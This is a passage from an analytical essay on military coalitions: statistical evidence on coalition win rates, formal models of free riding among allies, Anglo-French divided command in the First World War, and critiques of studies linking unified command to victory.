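| Both | 39% (206) | 59% (46) |

The overall win rate for coalitions is 20 percentage points higher than for lone belligerents. But democracies, which won most of their battles whether they fought in coalitions or alone, make up 61% of the coalitions and only 25% of the lone belligerents. If democracies had made up 61% of the lone belligerents too, the win rate for fighting alone would have been 51%, and the coalitions' lead would fall to about 7 points. Almost two-thirds of the raw gap therefore comes from the larger share of democracies in coalitions.

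Cappella Zielinski and colleagues concluded that non-democracies benefit from fighting together and democracies do not, perhaps because democracies already fight nearly as well as they can. The evidence for the benefit is thin, since it depends on 18 coalitions and the margin of error runs from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 44. The margin for democracies is similarly wide, from a loss of about 20 points to a gain of about 20, so the study could easily have missed a substantial benefit or cost.

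The same adjustment would be worth making for the full dataset, with American participation and non-state members as well as democracy. It would still leave out what commanders knew about their partners before agreeing to fight beside them. Cappella Zielinski and Grauer have since examined how such coalitions form in a 2026 article, "When Do Militaries Fight Battles Together?", announced in Boston University's *Cappella Zielinski Co-Authors New Research on Battlefield Coalition Formation*. Separating the effect of a partnership from the reasons for it requires explaining why armies combine for some battles and not others.

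Battle data are a better guide to efficiency than win rates for whole wars. Coalitions without American forces had about half the troops in their battles and won roughly as often as lone belligerents. Soldier for soldier, they seem to have fought about as well as armies without partners, which is better than one would expect from Sarrail's joke. However, with about 150 such coalitions, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, so they could still have lost a fair number of battles because of quarrels between partners.

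Larger coalitions may suffer more casualties for each one they inflict. In the world war battles that Cappella Zielinski and colleagues studied, coalitions of two inflicted 2.62 casualties for each one they suffered, while coalitions of three or more inflicted 1.99. This evidence is weak because only about ten coalitions in their comparison had three or more members, but RAND also concluded that smaller coalitions can operate more efficiently.

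All of these comparisons count only the troops who reached the battlefield. Forces that a member kept at home do not affect the coalition's measured efficiency, although their absence may be why it was outnumbered.

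## Estimating how much free riding weakens a coalition

A government that keeps troops at home while its partners fight may have nothing more to send, or it may be free riding, which means contributing less than it could because its partners' efforts will secure the shared benefit. Measuring free riding directly would require knowing what the same government would have sent without partners to rely on. Nobody can observe that, so researchers infer free riding from models of how much effort a government would choose to make. Their estimates depend heavily on what the models assume a government gives up by contributing and gains from victory.

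### A small model of effort

Suppose a lone state fights a coalition, and every government chooses how much effort to make. Each unit of effort uses resources worth 1, and a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Victory is worth 1 to the lone state and 1 to each member of the coalition, because every member can fully enjoy it, as when an aggressor is defeated.

Call the coalition's total effort A and the lone state's effort B. A government keeps adding effort until one more unit would bring it exactly as much as the unit costs. This gives two conditions:

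for a coalition member: B / (A + B)² = 1

for the lone state: A / (A + B)² = 1

Both conditions hold only when A and B are each 1/4, so each side wins half the time. Neither condition depends on the number of members, so a coalition of ten makes the same total effort as a coalition of two. If one member adds effort, the others reduce theirs by the same amount.

If a single government ruled both members of a coalition, it would value victory at 2, supply 4/9 against the lone state's 2/9, and win two-thirds of the time. Free riding therefore lowers the coalition's chance of victory from 67% to 50% in this example.

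The coalition does worse still when its members must divide the winnings. If two members split a prize of 1 equally, each gains only 1/2 from victory. Their total effort falls to 1/9, compared with 2/9 for the lone state, and they win a third of the time.

These results depend on every unit of effort costing the same, so that it makes no difference whether one state supplies 1/4 or two states supply 1/8 each. In a real war, later units probably cost more, because a government that has already sent its standing army must take workers out of factories to send anyone else. Sharing the effort then lowers the total cost, which favours larger coalitions.

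Suppose an effort of e costs e²/2, so that each unit costs more than the one before. A state fighting an equal opponent alone would supply 0.5 units of effort. With a partner, it would supply only about 0.35, but the two together would supply 0.70 and win 59% of the time. A coalition of four would win 67% of the time.

| Coalition of two against a lone state | Constant costs | Rising costs |
|---|---|---|
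| Victory is worth 1 to each member | 50% | 59% |
| The members split a prize of 1 equally | 33% | 50% |
| Victory is worth 1 to each member, and they act as one state | 67% | 67% |

Partners can therefore free ride and still be useful. With rising costs, each of the two partners makes 30% less effort than it would alone, but the coalition is still stronger than either would be alone.

### From a crisis to a war

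In *The effective power of military coalitions* (2025), the political scientists Brenton Kenkel and Kristopher Ramsay tried to estimate such effects from real disputes. Their model covers both war and the bargaining before it. Governments bargain based partly on how they expect to fare in a war, so even a dispute that ends peacefully contains some information about each side's strength.

The basic machinery is easiest to follow in an earlier and simpler version, which Kenkel and Ramsay (2016), in *A Quantitative Bargaining Theory of War*, set out in a few equations. In a war, each state chooses an effort e, which costs it c per unit. A force multiplier, m, converts that effort into fighting power. Side A's chance of winning is its share of the total fighting power:

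p = (sum of m × e over side A) / (sum of m × e over both sides)

This is the small model, except that some states' efforts count for more than others'. The share formula is a common assumption. In *Clausewitz on Auctions*, Häfner (2012) supported it by deriving it from a model of war as a tug-of-war over many battles, in which neither side recovers what it commits, whether it wins or loses.

The 2016 version has one payoff for each side, from which Kenkel and Ramsay subtract the effort costs of all its members. With constant unit costs, a side minimizes its costs by drawing all its effort from the member with the highest ratio of m to c, meaning the most fighting power per unit of cost. If the best ratio is R on side A and S on side B, side A wins with probability R / (R + S). A partner with a lower ratio adds nothing, so a coalition in this version is only as strong as its most efficient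 member. The same would happen if each member chose its own effort and valued victory at 1, because the less efficient members would leave all the fighting to the most efficient one.

Most real coalitions are less extreme than that, but a dominant partner also matters in other models. In *Collective Deterrence*, Wolford, Landry and Galambos (2026) found that whether a larger or more capable coalition deters better depends on how much one great power dominates it.

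Before any fighting, side A demands a share of whatever is in dispute, and side B accepts or refuses. If side B refuses, the two sides go to war, and each suffers some loss on top of the effort it puts in. Side A doesn't know exactly how large this extra loss would be for side B.

Suppose two sides are equally strong. Each would win half the time and spend 1/4 on effort, so each expects 0.25 from a war before the extra costs. Suppose also that side A's extra cost would be 0.05, and that side A believes side B's follows the exponential distribution that Kenkel and Ramsay use, with a mean of 0.6. Side A does best by demanding 0.80, which leaves 0.20 for side B. Side B will fight if its extra cost is below 0.05, which has a probability of 8%. Side A accepts this risk because a smaller demand would give up too much in the likely case that side B backs down.

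Suppose side A gains a partner with twice the fighting power for its money. Side A's chance of winning a war rises to 67%, its best demand rises to 0.99, and the probability of war doubles to 16%. A stronger coalition can therefore face more wars because it demands more. This could be one reason Wolford found that crises with a coalition escalate more often than others.

The 2025 article also estimates audience costs, the political damage a government suffers at home for backing down. If giving in carried an extra cost of 0.03 for side B in the first example, B would fight whenever its war cost was below 0.08, and the probability of war would rise from 8% to about 12%. Leaving out audience costs could distort the estimates of strength, since a government may stand firm because it expects to win or because looking weak would hurt it at home.

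### What predicts a force multiplier

Historical records do not include a state's force multiplier (m) or cost of effort (c), so Kenkel and Ramsay modelled both using observable characteristics. In the 2016 version, m depends on the state's GDP, population and military quality, while c depends on its imports as a share of GDP and on whether it is a democracy. Side A's uncertainty about the cost of war depends on features of the dispute, such as whether the opponents are neighbours or long-standing rivals.

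Each of these factors has a weight. If the weight on the logarithm of GDP were 0.5, a state with four times the GDP of another would have twice the multiplier. Kenkel and Ramsay estimated the weights from the record of 2,295 militarised disputes between 1816 and 2001, including which became wars and who won. Their method, structural estimation, assumes that governments behave as the model describes and finds the weights that make their recorded behaviour most likely.

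In 2016, Kenkel and Ramsay found "no discernible effects" of economic or political characteristics on states' ability and willingness to wage war. In the 2025 article, demographic and economic characteristics are the most important determinants of military effectiveness, and regime type and geopolitical considerations matter less. The later result is easier to believe, since population and wealth very likely affect fighting power. But such a large change between two versions of a project suggests that the estimates depend heavily on the details of the model.

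If the 2025 result is right, democracies would be valuable coalition partners mainly because they are large and rich. Their regime type would explain little of their effectiveness once their populations and economies are taken into account.

Kenkel and Ramsay also use the estimated model to simulate how disputes might have gone differently. For example, they test whether the United States could have greatly changed the course of the two world wars by joining sooner, even with allies that free rode on its effort. A simulation of this kind puts the United States on the Allied side from the start, lets every government choose its effort again, and recalculates the chance of victory. Simply adding American power to the Allied total would ignore any changes in the other governments' effort.

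If existing members can cut back when an ally joins, the ally's effect depends on its ratio of m to c. With constant costs and a shared benefit, an ally with the same ratio as the best existing member would not change the coalition's chance of winning, while one with twice that ratio would raise an even chance to 67%. The simulated effect of American entry therefore depends heavily on how high the American multiplier is assumed to be. In 1914 and 1939 the United States had an enormous economy and a small army, so a multiplier based on population and wealth may count forces that the country would have needed a long time to raise and ship to Europe.

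The Allies also won both world wars without the United States entering earlier. An early American army might have mattered most by shortening the wars and saving lives, effects that a formula for the chance of victory doesn't measure.

### Allies who arm against each other

Competition between partners can also help a coalition win. If the two members in the earlier example divide the prize of 1 in proportion to effort instead of equally, each has a reason to outdo the other. With constant costs, their total effort rises from 1/9 to 4/9 and their chance of victory from 33% to 67%. Each member's expected gain after costs stays at 1/9, because the extra effort cancels out the extra expected winnings.

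Niou and Zeigler's *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation* extends this logic to allies who fear an attack from each other. In their model, three players have resources that add up to 1, and each decides how much to spend on arms. Two of them ally against the third. If the allies win, they keep what they haven't spent and divide the loser's remaining resources in proportion to their arms. But with probability v, the alliance collapses and all three fight one another.

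If the outsider has a share w of all resources, the equations of Niou and Zeigler put the probability that it loses at

(1 + w + v(1 − w)) / 3.

With three equal players and no risk that the alliance collapses, the allies have twice the outsider's resources, but they free ride on each other, so the outsider loses only 44% of the time. If the alliance has a 50% chance of collapsing, the outsider loses 56% of the time. Niou and Zeigler call this the alliance paradox. An ally that spends too little on arms is exposed to its partner, so mistrust makes both allies spend more.

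Rivalry between allies can greatly increase how much the weaker one spends on arms. In one example, the stronger ally has 46% of all resources, the weaker one 29% and the outsider 25%. Without rivalry, the stronger ally spends about 37% of its resources on arms and the weaker one just over 1%, an extreme case of what the economist Mancur Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. With a 50% chance that the alliance will collapse, the stronger ally spends 35% and the weaker one 45%.

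The equations give a government little reason to look for partners it distrusts. The 56% chance of defeating the outsider includes wars in which one ally also defeats the other, and the chance that the two stay together and win falls from 44% to 28%. Niou and Zeigler acknowledge that alliances gain strength at the expense of stability, but they also write that moderate rivalry "considerably raises" each ally's payoff when the three players are equal. By their formula, the payoff rises by about 1% at most, from 0.1235 to 0.125, and the allies are worse off than without rivalry once the chance of collapse exceeds 50%.

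The paradox also requires that weapons bought out of fear of an ally still help against the common enemy, and often they won't. Niou and Zeigler cite the wartime alliance of Mao and Chiang Kai-shek against Japan, but each had good reason to save troops for a later fight against the other. The model also rules out one of the greatest dangers of a distrustful alliance, that one ally joins the enemy.

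Niou and Zeigler did not estimate their model from data, but they cite Zeigler's earlier finding that roughly 75% of rebel alliances in civil wars were between groups that had fought each other or were ideologically opposed. States also have reason to mistrust their partners, since members of almost half the winning coalitions studied in *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power* later fought each other. But we cannot tell from either finding whether rivals contribute more than friends do.

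They also cite the recent rise in defence spending in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which they attribute to doubts about whether NATO would defend these countries against Russia. Those governments feared that an ally would fail to help, not that it would attack them. The Russian threat had also grown, which alone could explain much of the increase.

### How far a model can measure free riding

The alternative to a model like Kenkel and Ramsay's is to add up CINC scores, but these also rest on assumptions and measure even relative power poorly. Kenkel and Carroll found in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* that the standard capability ratio is "barely better than random guessing" at predicting the outcomes of militarised disputes. A sensible response is to use the record of disputes to determine how much population or wealth should count.

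Still, the record alone can't separate a state's effectiveness from its cost of effort. Suppose each unit of a state's effort became twice as effective but also twice as costly. Under the 2016 equations, the state would halve its effort, field the same fighting power and bear the same total cost, so its wars and bargains would look the same as before. Kenkel and Ramsay could separate the two only by deciding in advance which characteristics affect which. They let democracy, for example, influence the cost of effort but not effectiveness, although it might influence both. They listed trying different variables among their next steps.

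The 2016 data also contain less information about coalitions than the number of disputes suggests. The 2,295 disputes had 5,451 participants, only 861 more than if every dispute had been one against one. More than 60% of the disputes must therefore have had just two participants, neither of which had a partner to free ride on. These disputes help to estimate the strength of individual states but not how much effort partners hold back, so the estimate of that must depend more heavily on the model's assumptions about effort. In the small model, assuming rising rather than constant costs of effort was enough to raise a coalition's chance of victory from 50% to 59%.

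Even direct data on effort would not show for certain how much free riding weakens a coalition. *Free Riding, Network Effects, and Burden Sharing in Defense Cooperation Networks* links dense networks of defence cooperation agreements between states to lower defence effort. It offers two explanations. One is free riding, and the other is that cooperation becomes cheaper and more efficient when partners adopt similar policies. In the second case, a government spends less because it does not need to spend as much, and its coalition may be no weaker.

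Force multipliers seem to be measurements, but rough ones, because a different history of disputes would have produced different values. An estimate of the power lost to free riding is closer to a calculation from assumptions. It is reasonable to expect a coalition to fall short of its members' combined power when they share the benefits of victory and choose their efforts separately, but these studies don't establish by how much. A better estimate would need evidence of what each government had available, what it sent and why it kept the rest. Historians can find much of that evidence in the archives for a few well-documented wars.

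## Britain and France, 1914–1918: the cost of divided command

The First World War is one of the best-documented wars, and its records show in detail how Britain and France bargained over the use of their armies. The two countries fought Germany side by side on the Western Front from August 1914 but did not accept a common commander until the spring of 1918, when a German offensive threatened to separate their armies.

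### Separate orders in 1914

Lord Kitchener, Britain's war minister, told Sir John French, who led the British Expeditionary Force in France, to keep losses to a minimum, because Britain had few reinforcements for this small army and needed other troops to defend its empire. He also told Sir John that his command was to be "entirely an independent one", so he would never come under the orders of an Allied general. But Joseph Joffre, the French commander-in-chief, believed he had authority over all Allied troops in the theatre. In *Practice Makes Perfect*, Cappella Zielinski and Grauer trace the quarrels of the next few weeks to this disagreement.

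According to the orders, Kitchener was cautious because Britain had one small army on the continent and could not quickly replace it. In a model of effort, his caution might instead count as free riding, since Britain was limiting its own risks while France did most of the fighting.

In late August the Germans mauled the British force at Mons and during the retreat that followed. Joffre then planned a counter-offensive along the river Marne and needed the British to take a place in the line. Sir John wanted to avoid exposing his troops and to be able to withdraw them if necessary. Joffre went to Sir John's headquarters several times to plead with him, the French appealed to Kitchener and others in London, and the two armies changed the positions of some units at the last minute. According to Cappella Zielinski and Grauer, the bickering delayed the offensive and gave the Germans more time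 to prepare their defences. They don't estimate how many lives were lost because of the delay, and the Allies stopped the German advance anyway.

Cooperation improved once the battle began, largely because Sir John agreed to follow Joffre's direction until the battle ended. He explained that everything depended on the timing of the two armies' movements. Afterwards he insisted on his independence again, with Kitchener's support.

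In October the Allies agreed on a compromise for the fighting around Ypres in Belgium. Sir John commanded all the British troops, and Ferdinand Foch commanded the French troops in the area and worked alongside him. The two forces soon became so mixed that, as the British general Henry Wilson wrote, "no order can be issued without the other's approval". This arrangement was slow because neither army had enough people who spoke both languages, a problem Morey mentions in his study of command. The Allies still held Ypres, and Cappella Zielinski and Grauer think that splitting authority was necessary to get two partners with different aims to fight together at all.

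### Two offensives in 1917

For the next three years the Allies had no common headquarters. In *Coalition Warfare: A Successful Experiment in Combined Command* (1971), the American officer James Agnew describes separate national chains of command, joined only by diplomats, liaison officers and occasional conferences. The Allies had no formal system for sharing intelligence, no planning agency and no common supply organisation.

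Agnew's main example of the damage done by divided command is the two failed offensives of 1917. Robert Nivelle, who had replaced Joffre, wanted to break through towards Laon in northern France. Douglas Haig, the British commander, preferred to attack in Flanders. Nivelle appealed to the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, and the British cabinet secretly placed Haig under Nivelle for the offensive. Nivelle's own staff and members of the French government also doubted the plan, but they gave in when he threatened to resign. The attack failed and set off a mutiny in the French army. Haig then went ahead in Flanders, where, by Agnew's figures, he lost 250,000 men to gain five miles of useless ground.

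Agnew argues that a supreme headquarters could have compared the two plans, put the Allies' full strength behind the better one, or rejected both. That is possible, but a single commander who can stop two armies from working at cross purposes can also commit both to a bad plan. The obvious candidate for supreme commander in early 1917 was Nivelle. The British government did put its army under a French commander for Nivelle's offensive, and the result was a disaster.

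### The council and the missing reserve

Another defeat pushed the Allies towards closer cooperation. In October 1917, German and Austro-Hungarian forces routed the Italian army at Caporetto. On 7 November, British, French and Italian leaders met at Rapallo in Italy and created the Supreme War Council, a regular meeting of heads of government with a permanent staff of military representatives at Versailles. The United States joined soon afterwards. The council could review national war plans and propose changes, but each commander still answered to his own government.

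Tasker Bliss, the American military representative, objected that the Supreme War Council gave the Allies political control when they needed military control. He later conceded that it had done more good than he expected, because it made each head of government consider the others' problems. *Supreme War Council* (Greenhalgh 2016) identifies control of Allied shipping as the council's most significant achievement. *The Rise and Fall of a Coalition* (DiDomenico 2017) similarly argues that the council could not direct the armies, but that it worked out what resources the Allies had, which gave a later commander a basis for planning.

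The council's most ambitious military project was a general reserve that could move to any threatened part of the front. In February 1918 a committee under Foch asked for 30 divisions (13 French, 10 British and 7 Italian). Haig refused to supply his share. He and Philippe Pétain, who had replaced Nivelle, preferred a private arrangement to send each other divisions in an emergency. Agnew quotes a letter in which Henry Rawlinson, the British member of the committee, reported that it could not organise the reserve because of Haig's refusal. This letter is better evidence than Chemins de mémoire's *21 mars 1918*, a French government history page that describes the reserve as a force Foch could deploy.

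Haig and Pétain resisted the reserve because neither could count on a division once it was there, and the other army might need it first. Their private arrangement let each decide how much he could spare when the time came. This was also its weakness, since Germany was most likely to attack in a way that made both want to keep their troops.

### March 1918

Germany attacked on 21 March 1918. Russia had left the war, which freed German troops for the west, and Germany wanted to win before the United States could deploy its full strength. Within days the offensive had almost destroyed the British Fifth Army and opened a gap between the British and French forces.

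On the night of 24 March 1918, Pétain told Haig that if the Germans kept pressing, the French troops nearby would withdraw to the southwest to cover Paris. The British would probably have fallen back towards the Channel ports, so the two armies would have moved apart. Each retreat made sense for the army making it, but the two together could have lost the war. Haig, who had blocked the general reserve three weeks earlier, asked London for a supreme commander who could overrule Pétain.

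British and French leaders met at Doullens on 26 March 1918 and gave Foch the task of coordinating their armies. By 29 March he had sent French divisions into the British sector, and the German advance had slowed.

After the war, writers argued in the press over how much of this was due to Foch, and the Australian war historian Charles Bean kept cuttings about the argument in his *Diaries, AWM38 3DRL 606/251/1*. One writer claimed that Pétain had broken a promise to counter-attack with six divisions and that the French moved only after Foch took charge. His opponent replied that 42 French divisions had massed to help the British between 21 March and 3 April. That figure doesn't settle much, because more than half of that period came after Foch's appointment. Another cutting credits Foch with saving Amiens "by a margin of hours".

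Agnew's own evidence suggests a more modest effect. On 25 March, the day before Doullens, a diarist at British headquarters expected French reinforcements by the end of the month, so some of the help that arrived under Foch was already on its way. Foch may have brought it sooner, sent more of it and, perhaps most importantly, prevented the French withdrawal towards Paris that Pétain had threatened. Any of those could have decided the battle, but nobody knows whether Pétain would have withdrawn.

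### What Foch could and couldn't order

The agreement at Doullens only let Foch coordinate, and on 3 April the Allies met at Beauvais to give him more authority. The text of that agreement, *Ferdinand Foch's Appointment as Allied Supreme Commander, 3 April 1918*, entrusts him with the "strategic direction of military operations". The British, French and American commanders kept tactical control of their armies, and each could appeal to his government if he thought an order from Foch endangered his army. According to *Abbeville Conference*, a short reference entry, Foch received the title of commander-in-chief of the Allied armies in France on 14 April, although Agnew gives the date as 14 May.

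Italy never accepted even this much and treated Foch as a coordinator without authority over its army. The other governments could in principle have withdrawn their forces altogether. According to Agnew, the arrangement succeeded largely because the people involved, especially Foch and Haig, chose to cooperate. Greenhalgh thinks the Supreme War Council also helped, because governments that had worked together for several months found a supreme commander easier to accept.

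John Pershing, the American commander, had been the most stubborn defender of a separate national army. His orders from Washington described the American forces as "separate and distinct". The British and French wanted to use American soldiers as replacements in their depleted units, or at least to put American divisions wherever the line was weakest. Pershing refused, arguing that the soldiers could lose their national identity, that mixed units would disrupt command, and that training would be uneven. Morey adds two political worries, that scattered divisions would hurt morale and that Americans would get little credit for what they did under foreign generals.

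As DiDomenico explains, Pershing's refusal meant that the Allies had to find enough ships to carry and supply complete American divisions while German submarines were sinking many vessels. The immediate loss of soldiers was probably small, since the United States had only 97,000 troops in France in February 1918, fewer than half as many as Haig had lost in Flanders. On 28 March Pershing gave way and offered Foch every American soldier in France for the duration of the emergency. In return for accepting a common commander, he won recognition of an American army with its own part of the front, though some American units stayed with the French and British until the end of the war.

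### Counting the cost

Agnew makes the boldest claim about the harm done by divided command, suggesting that total casualties might have been 25% lower if the Allies had unified their command a year earlier. If the same percentage applied to the roughly 7.6 million battle deaths he cites, about 1.9 million fewer people would have died.

He doesn't explain the figure, but it is close to what one would get by ending the war a year early, since 12 of its about 51 months is 24%. If he calculated it that way, he assumed what he needed to show, that a supreme commander would have won in 1917. The figure also includes deaths on every front, many of which had nothing to do with command in France.

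Agnew's one detailed example is weak evidence of the cost of divided command. In November 1917, about 400 British tanks broke through the German line near Cambrai and advanced four and a half miles within hours, but the Germans closed the gap after several days. Agnew writes that with ten divisions from a general reserve, the attack could have reached Coblenz, on the Rhine about 300 kilometres from Cambrai. No Allied offensive on the Western Front had come close to advancing that far, and Agnew acknowledges that the claim about Coblenz may be speculation. A much more modest claim is plausible, that a reserve would have turned a local success into a larger one.

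Unified command also came at almost the same time as several other changes. Foch's armies stopped the last of five German offensives in July 1918 and then attacked until the armistice in November. During those months American troops were arriving in large numbers, and the Germans had used up much of their strength in their attacks. Agnew lists American reinforcement, the failure of the German submarine campaign and German miscalculation among the causes of victory, and Morey agrees that the American contribution "cannot be discounted".

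We can partly separate the causes by when the Americans arrived. There were too few American troops in March to explain why the line held, so French help and better coordination deserve more of the credit. By the summer and autumn, there were enough Americans to replace Allied losses and keep up the pressure, so a coalition with no supreme commander might still have won, though probably more slowly. American entry also helped cause the crisis that led to Foch's appointment, because Germany attacked in March partly to win before most of the Americans arrived.

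Germany fought on the Western Front without a partner and did not have to negotiate over command there, but it still lost. Divided command seems to have made the Allied victory slower and riskier, and in March 1918 it nearly prevented that victory, but the extra strength of several partners outweighed what they lost by quarrelling.

### Thirty coalitions and three kinds of command

One case can't show whether unified command usually helps. Morey's 2018 conference paper tests this on 188 warring sides. He divides them into four groups: states fighting alone, and coalitions with independent, joint or unified commands. Under independent commands, states agree on a plan and then each runs its own forces. A joint command is a committee of two or more commanders. A unified command gives one commander operational authority over all the forces. The 1991 Gulf War coalition counts as a joint command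 because the American general Norman Schwarzkopf shared command with a Saudi general.

Morey gives the following chances of victory, with other influences held constant:

| Command | Predicted chance of victory |
|---|---|
| No coalition | 21% |
| Independent | 33% |
| Joint | 49% |
| Unified | 63% |

The 21% for sides without a coalition is lower than the 42% from Morey's simplest model because his full model also includes who started the war, and the side that didn't start it usually does worse. His coefficients give a lone non-democracy attacked by an equally strong enemy about a 20% chance of winning.

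The percentages rise neatly partly because Morey codes the four groups as 0, 1, 2 and 3 and assumes that each step has the same effect on the log-odds of victory (the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of not winning). When he drops that assumption, the order stays the same and unified commands keep a clear advantage, but the estimates for independent and joint commands fall and become less certain.

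None of the differences between neighbouring groups is statistically significant. If there were no real difference, a gap at least as large would appear by chance about 28% of the time between independent commands and no coalition, 31% between joint and independent commands, and 45% between unified and joint commands. Only the gap between unified command and no coalition falls below the usual 5% threshold, at about 1%. The gap between joint command and no coalition narrowly misses it, at 5.2%.

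Morey classifies 17 of the 30 coalitions as unified, ten as joint and only three as independent. The independent ones are the Balkan states, which won their 1912 war against the Ottoman Empire, and the Arab coalitions that lost to Israel in 1948 and 1973. Three wars, two of them against the same enemy, are too few to conclude much about independent commands.

In *Centralized command and coalition victory*, the journal version of the conference paper, Morey (2020) again concludes that the odds of victory increase as states surrender more control.

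### Adding partners without adding power

The percentages in Morey's table also omit part of the disadvantage of fighting in a coalition. They compare types of command with the number of states held constant, but a lone state needs at least one partner to set up a coalition command. In his model, each step towards unified command adds 0.675 to the log-odds of victory, each additional democracy adds 0.321, and each additional non-democracy subtracts 0.463.

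Take a group of non-democracies that is exactly as strong as its enemy and did not start the war. Morey's coefficients give these chances of victory:

| Number of states | Independent | Joint | Unified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 37% | 54% |
| 3 | 16% | 27% | 43% |
| 5 | 7% | 13% | 23% |

A lone non-democracy with the same relative power has a 20% chance. Three such states with only a shared plan do worse, because the plan adds 0.675 and the two extra members subtract 0.926, for a net loss of 0.251. Five non-democracies do slightly better than a lone state, but only with a unified command. The model's estimates are much higher for democracies, at 35% for one alone and 67% for three with only a shared plan.

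How reliable is the result for the three non-democracies? The estimates have standard errors of 0.272 for command and 0.209 for each additional state, or 0.418 for two states. The uncertainty of the combined figure also depends on how closely the errors in the two estimates are related, which Morey doesn't report. But even the most favourable case, in which the errors offset each other as much as mathematically possible, leaves a standard error of

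0.418 − 0.272 = 0.146.

The net loss of 0.251 is then 1.7 standard errors, still short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. If the errors were unrelated, the standard error would be about 0.5, twice the loss. The data therefore can't show whether three non-democracies with only a shared plan do worse or better than a lone one.

These comparisons also call for caution because the model gives power an implausibly small effect. Moving from equal power to a two-to-one advantage raises a lone non-democracy's chance of victory by only about one percentage point, from 20% to 21%. The three states would need 4.6 times their enemy's power to make up for the net loss of 0.251. CINC scores therefore probably do a poor job of holding power equal.

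### The advantage of surviving

Morey records each coalition by the most integrated command it reached during the war. The Allies on the Western Front therefore count as a unified command that won, although they had fought for almost 44 of the war's 51 months before Foch's appointment. If Germany had won in March 1918, Morey would have recorded the same coalition as losing under a less integrated command.

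Comparing coalitions that appointed a single commander with those that never did favours unified command, because a coalition must last long enough to appoint one. Suppose 20 coalitions start with only a shared plan, and half of them lose in the first year. The ten survivors each appoint a single commander, and seven of them win, exactly as they would have without him. Unified commands would then have won 70% of their wars and the others none, even though the commanders made no difference. Medical researchers call this immortal time bias. Patients who must live for a year before they can receive a treatment will seem to benefit from it, because those who die sooner are counted as untreated.

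In the one exception to his rule, Morey classes Germany and Austria-Hungary as a joint command because their attempt at a unified command on the Eastern Front lasted less than a month. The exception is sensible, but he had to decide how long a command must last before it counts. Foch's authority was also weaker than Morey's definition implies. It requires a commander who can send orders directly to all units and have them carried out, but the Beauvais agreement left tactical control with the national commanders and gave them a right of appeal.

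Crises could create the opposite bias. Morey observes that states usually give up control only when they have no other choice, as in 1918. If coalitions tend to unify command when they are losing, unified commands will start in bad situations, and their record will understate how much they help. The biases may partly cancel out, but with only one label per war, nobody can tell by how much.

A further complication is that a country that supplies most of the troops and equipment can more easily insist on choosing the commander, and its strength may also be the reason the coalition wins. Morey credits Dwight Eisenhower, the Allied supreme commander in Europe in the Second World War, with helping to end Winston Churchill's campaign for an invasion of the Balkans by refusing to release any landing craft. In a footnote, he adds that it "did not hurt" that the craft belonged to the Americans. Eisenhower's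 position and American ownership of the craft both worked against Churchill, who might have lost the argument whoever was in command.

### The Arab states in 1948

Morey's main example of weak command is the Arab coalition that fought Israel in 1948. Morey thinks its original plan was good. Several armies would attack from different directions, split the Israeli forces and keep Israel from reinforcing every threatened point at once. But the plan broke down before the fighting started, and the coalition had no common command to make a new one. The Arab armies attacked separately, and when Israel struck back, each in effect faced it alone.

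Britain and France also had no common command when they planned the Marne offensive in 1914. But Joffre and Sir John French reached a bargain before the battle, and Sir John followed Joffre's direction while the bargain lasted. The Arab governments made no such bargain. Morey says they were at first unable to operate together and later unwilling to.

That unwillingness complicates the lesson, because governments that distrust each other are reluctant to put their armies under a common commander and also unlikely to take risks to rescue one another. The weak command would then be a result of the distrust as well as a cause of the defeat. A supreme commander appointed on paper might have been ignored. Morey acknowledges in his conclusion that centralised command depends on trust, but his model does not measure it.

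His account also doesn't compare how many troops each side had in the field. If the Arab states sent too few, better coordination might not have been enough.

### One commander or a suitable arrangement?

In *War by coalition* (2016), Kelly Grieco argues that the most effective coalitions have joint political and military planning and a free flow of information among members, as well as a single commander with an integrated staff. She combines a statistical analysis of coalition wars from 1816 to 2007 with studies of France and Britain in the First World War and in May and June 1940. She finds that differences in these institutions explain why some coalitions fight better than others, and why the same coalition fights better at some times than at others.

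Following one coalition over time removes some of the problems in Morey's comparison. Britain and France had the same languages and much the same rivalries in 1918 as in 1914, so those can't explain why they fought better together at the end. But by 1918 the two armies had fought beside each other for nearly four years, and earlier battle data suggest that such experience may improve a coalition's chances by itself.

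Grieco's three institutions also help explain the contribution of the Supreme War Council, which had no power to command but gave the Allies a place to plan together and exchange information before Foch took over. If Grieco is right, giving Foch the same title in 1914 would have achieved less, because he would have had no such organisation to support him.

In *Organizing for performance*, Cappella Zielinski and Grauer argue that the best command structure for a coalition depends on what each partner brings. The structure has to make efficient use of contributions that may differ greatly in size and discourage partners from free riding or shirking. They argue that a coalition with the wrong structure for its members will fight poorly, and they support this with evidence from Anglo-French operations in the First World War and Axis operations in the Second.

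Their theory explains Ypres better than a simple preference for unity does. Britain would not have accepted Joffre as supreme commander in October 1914, and insisting might have lost him British cooperation. By 1918 the danger was great enough that both countries wanted a supreme commander. But the theory is harder to test than Morey's, because a researcher who already knows which coalitions fought well may be tempted to judge their command structures suitable. To avoid that, researchers would have to specify the suitable structure from the partners' resources before looking at the results.

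In *How Friends Fight* (2023), Casey Mahoney argues that command institutions give partners credible information, which solves some bargaining problems between them but worsens others. He predicts that these institutions improve strategic decisions when bargaining power is evenly spread among the members and hamper them when it isn't. His dataset records command arrangements for each front and each side on every day of coalition wars from 1900 to 2003. It can therefore distinguish the Allies' command arrangements in February 1918 from those in April 1918, which Morey's single label for the whole war cannot do.

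Mahoney and Morey measure different things, and a coalition may make poor strategic choices and still win a war, so their findings don't directly contradict each other. For a coalition with one dominant member, however, Morey's results favour putting all its forces under one commander, while Mahoney's suggest that a strong common command could make its strategy worse. Britain and France were close enough in strength that neither could dictate to the other, whereas Germany's partners on the Eastern Front in the Second World War were in a much weaker position.

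## The Axis armies at Stalingrad: the weakest member of a coalition

Germany dominated its coalition on the Eastern Front, so it did not have to bargain over a supreme commander as Britain and France had. But its partners had much weaker armies. In the autumn of 1942, Romanian, Italian and Hungarian troops guarded the flanks of the German Sixth Army while it fought for Stalingrad, a city on the Volga. Between November 1942 and January 1943, Soviet offensives broke through these armies one after another. The Sixth Army was trapped in the city and surrendered soon afterwards.

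### How a mostly strong front can fail

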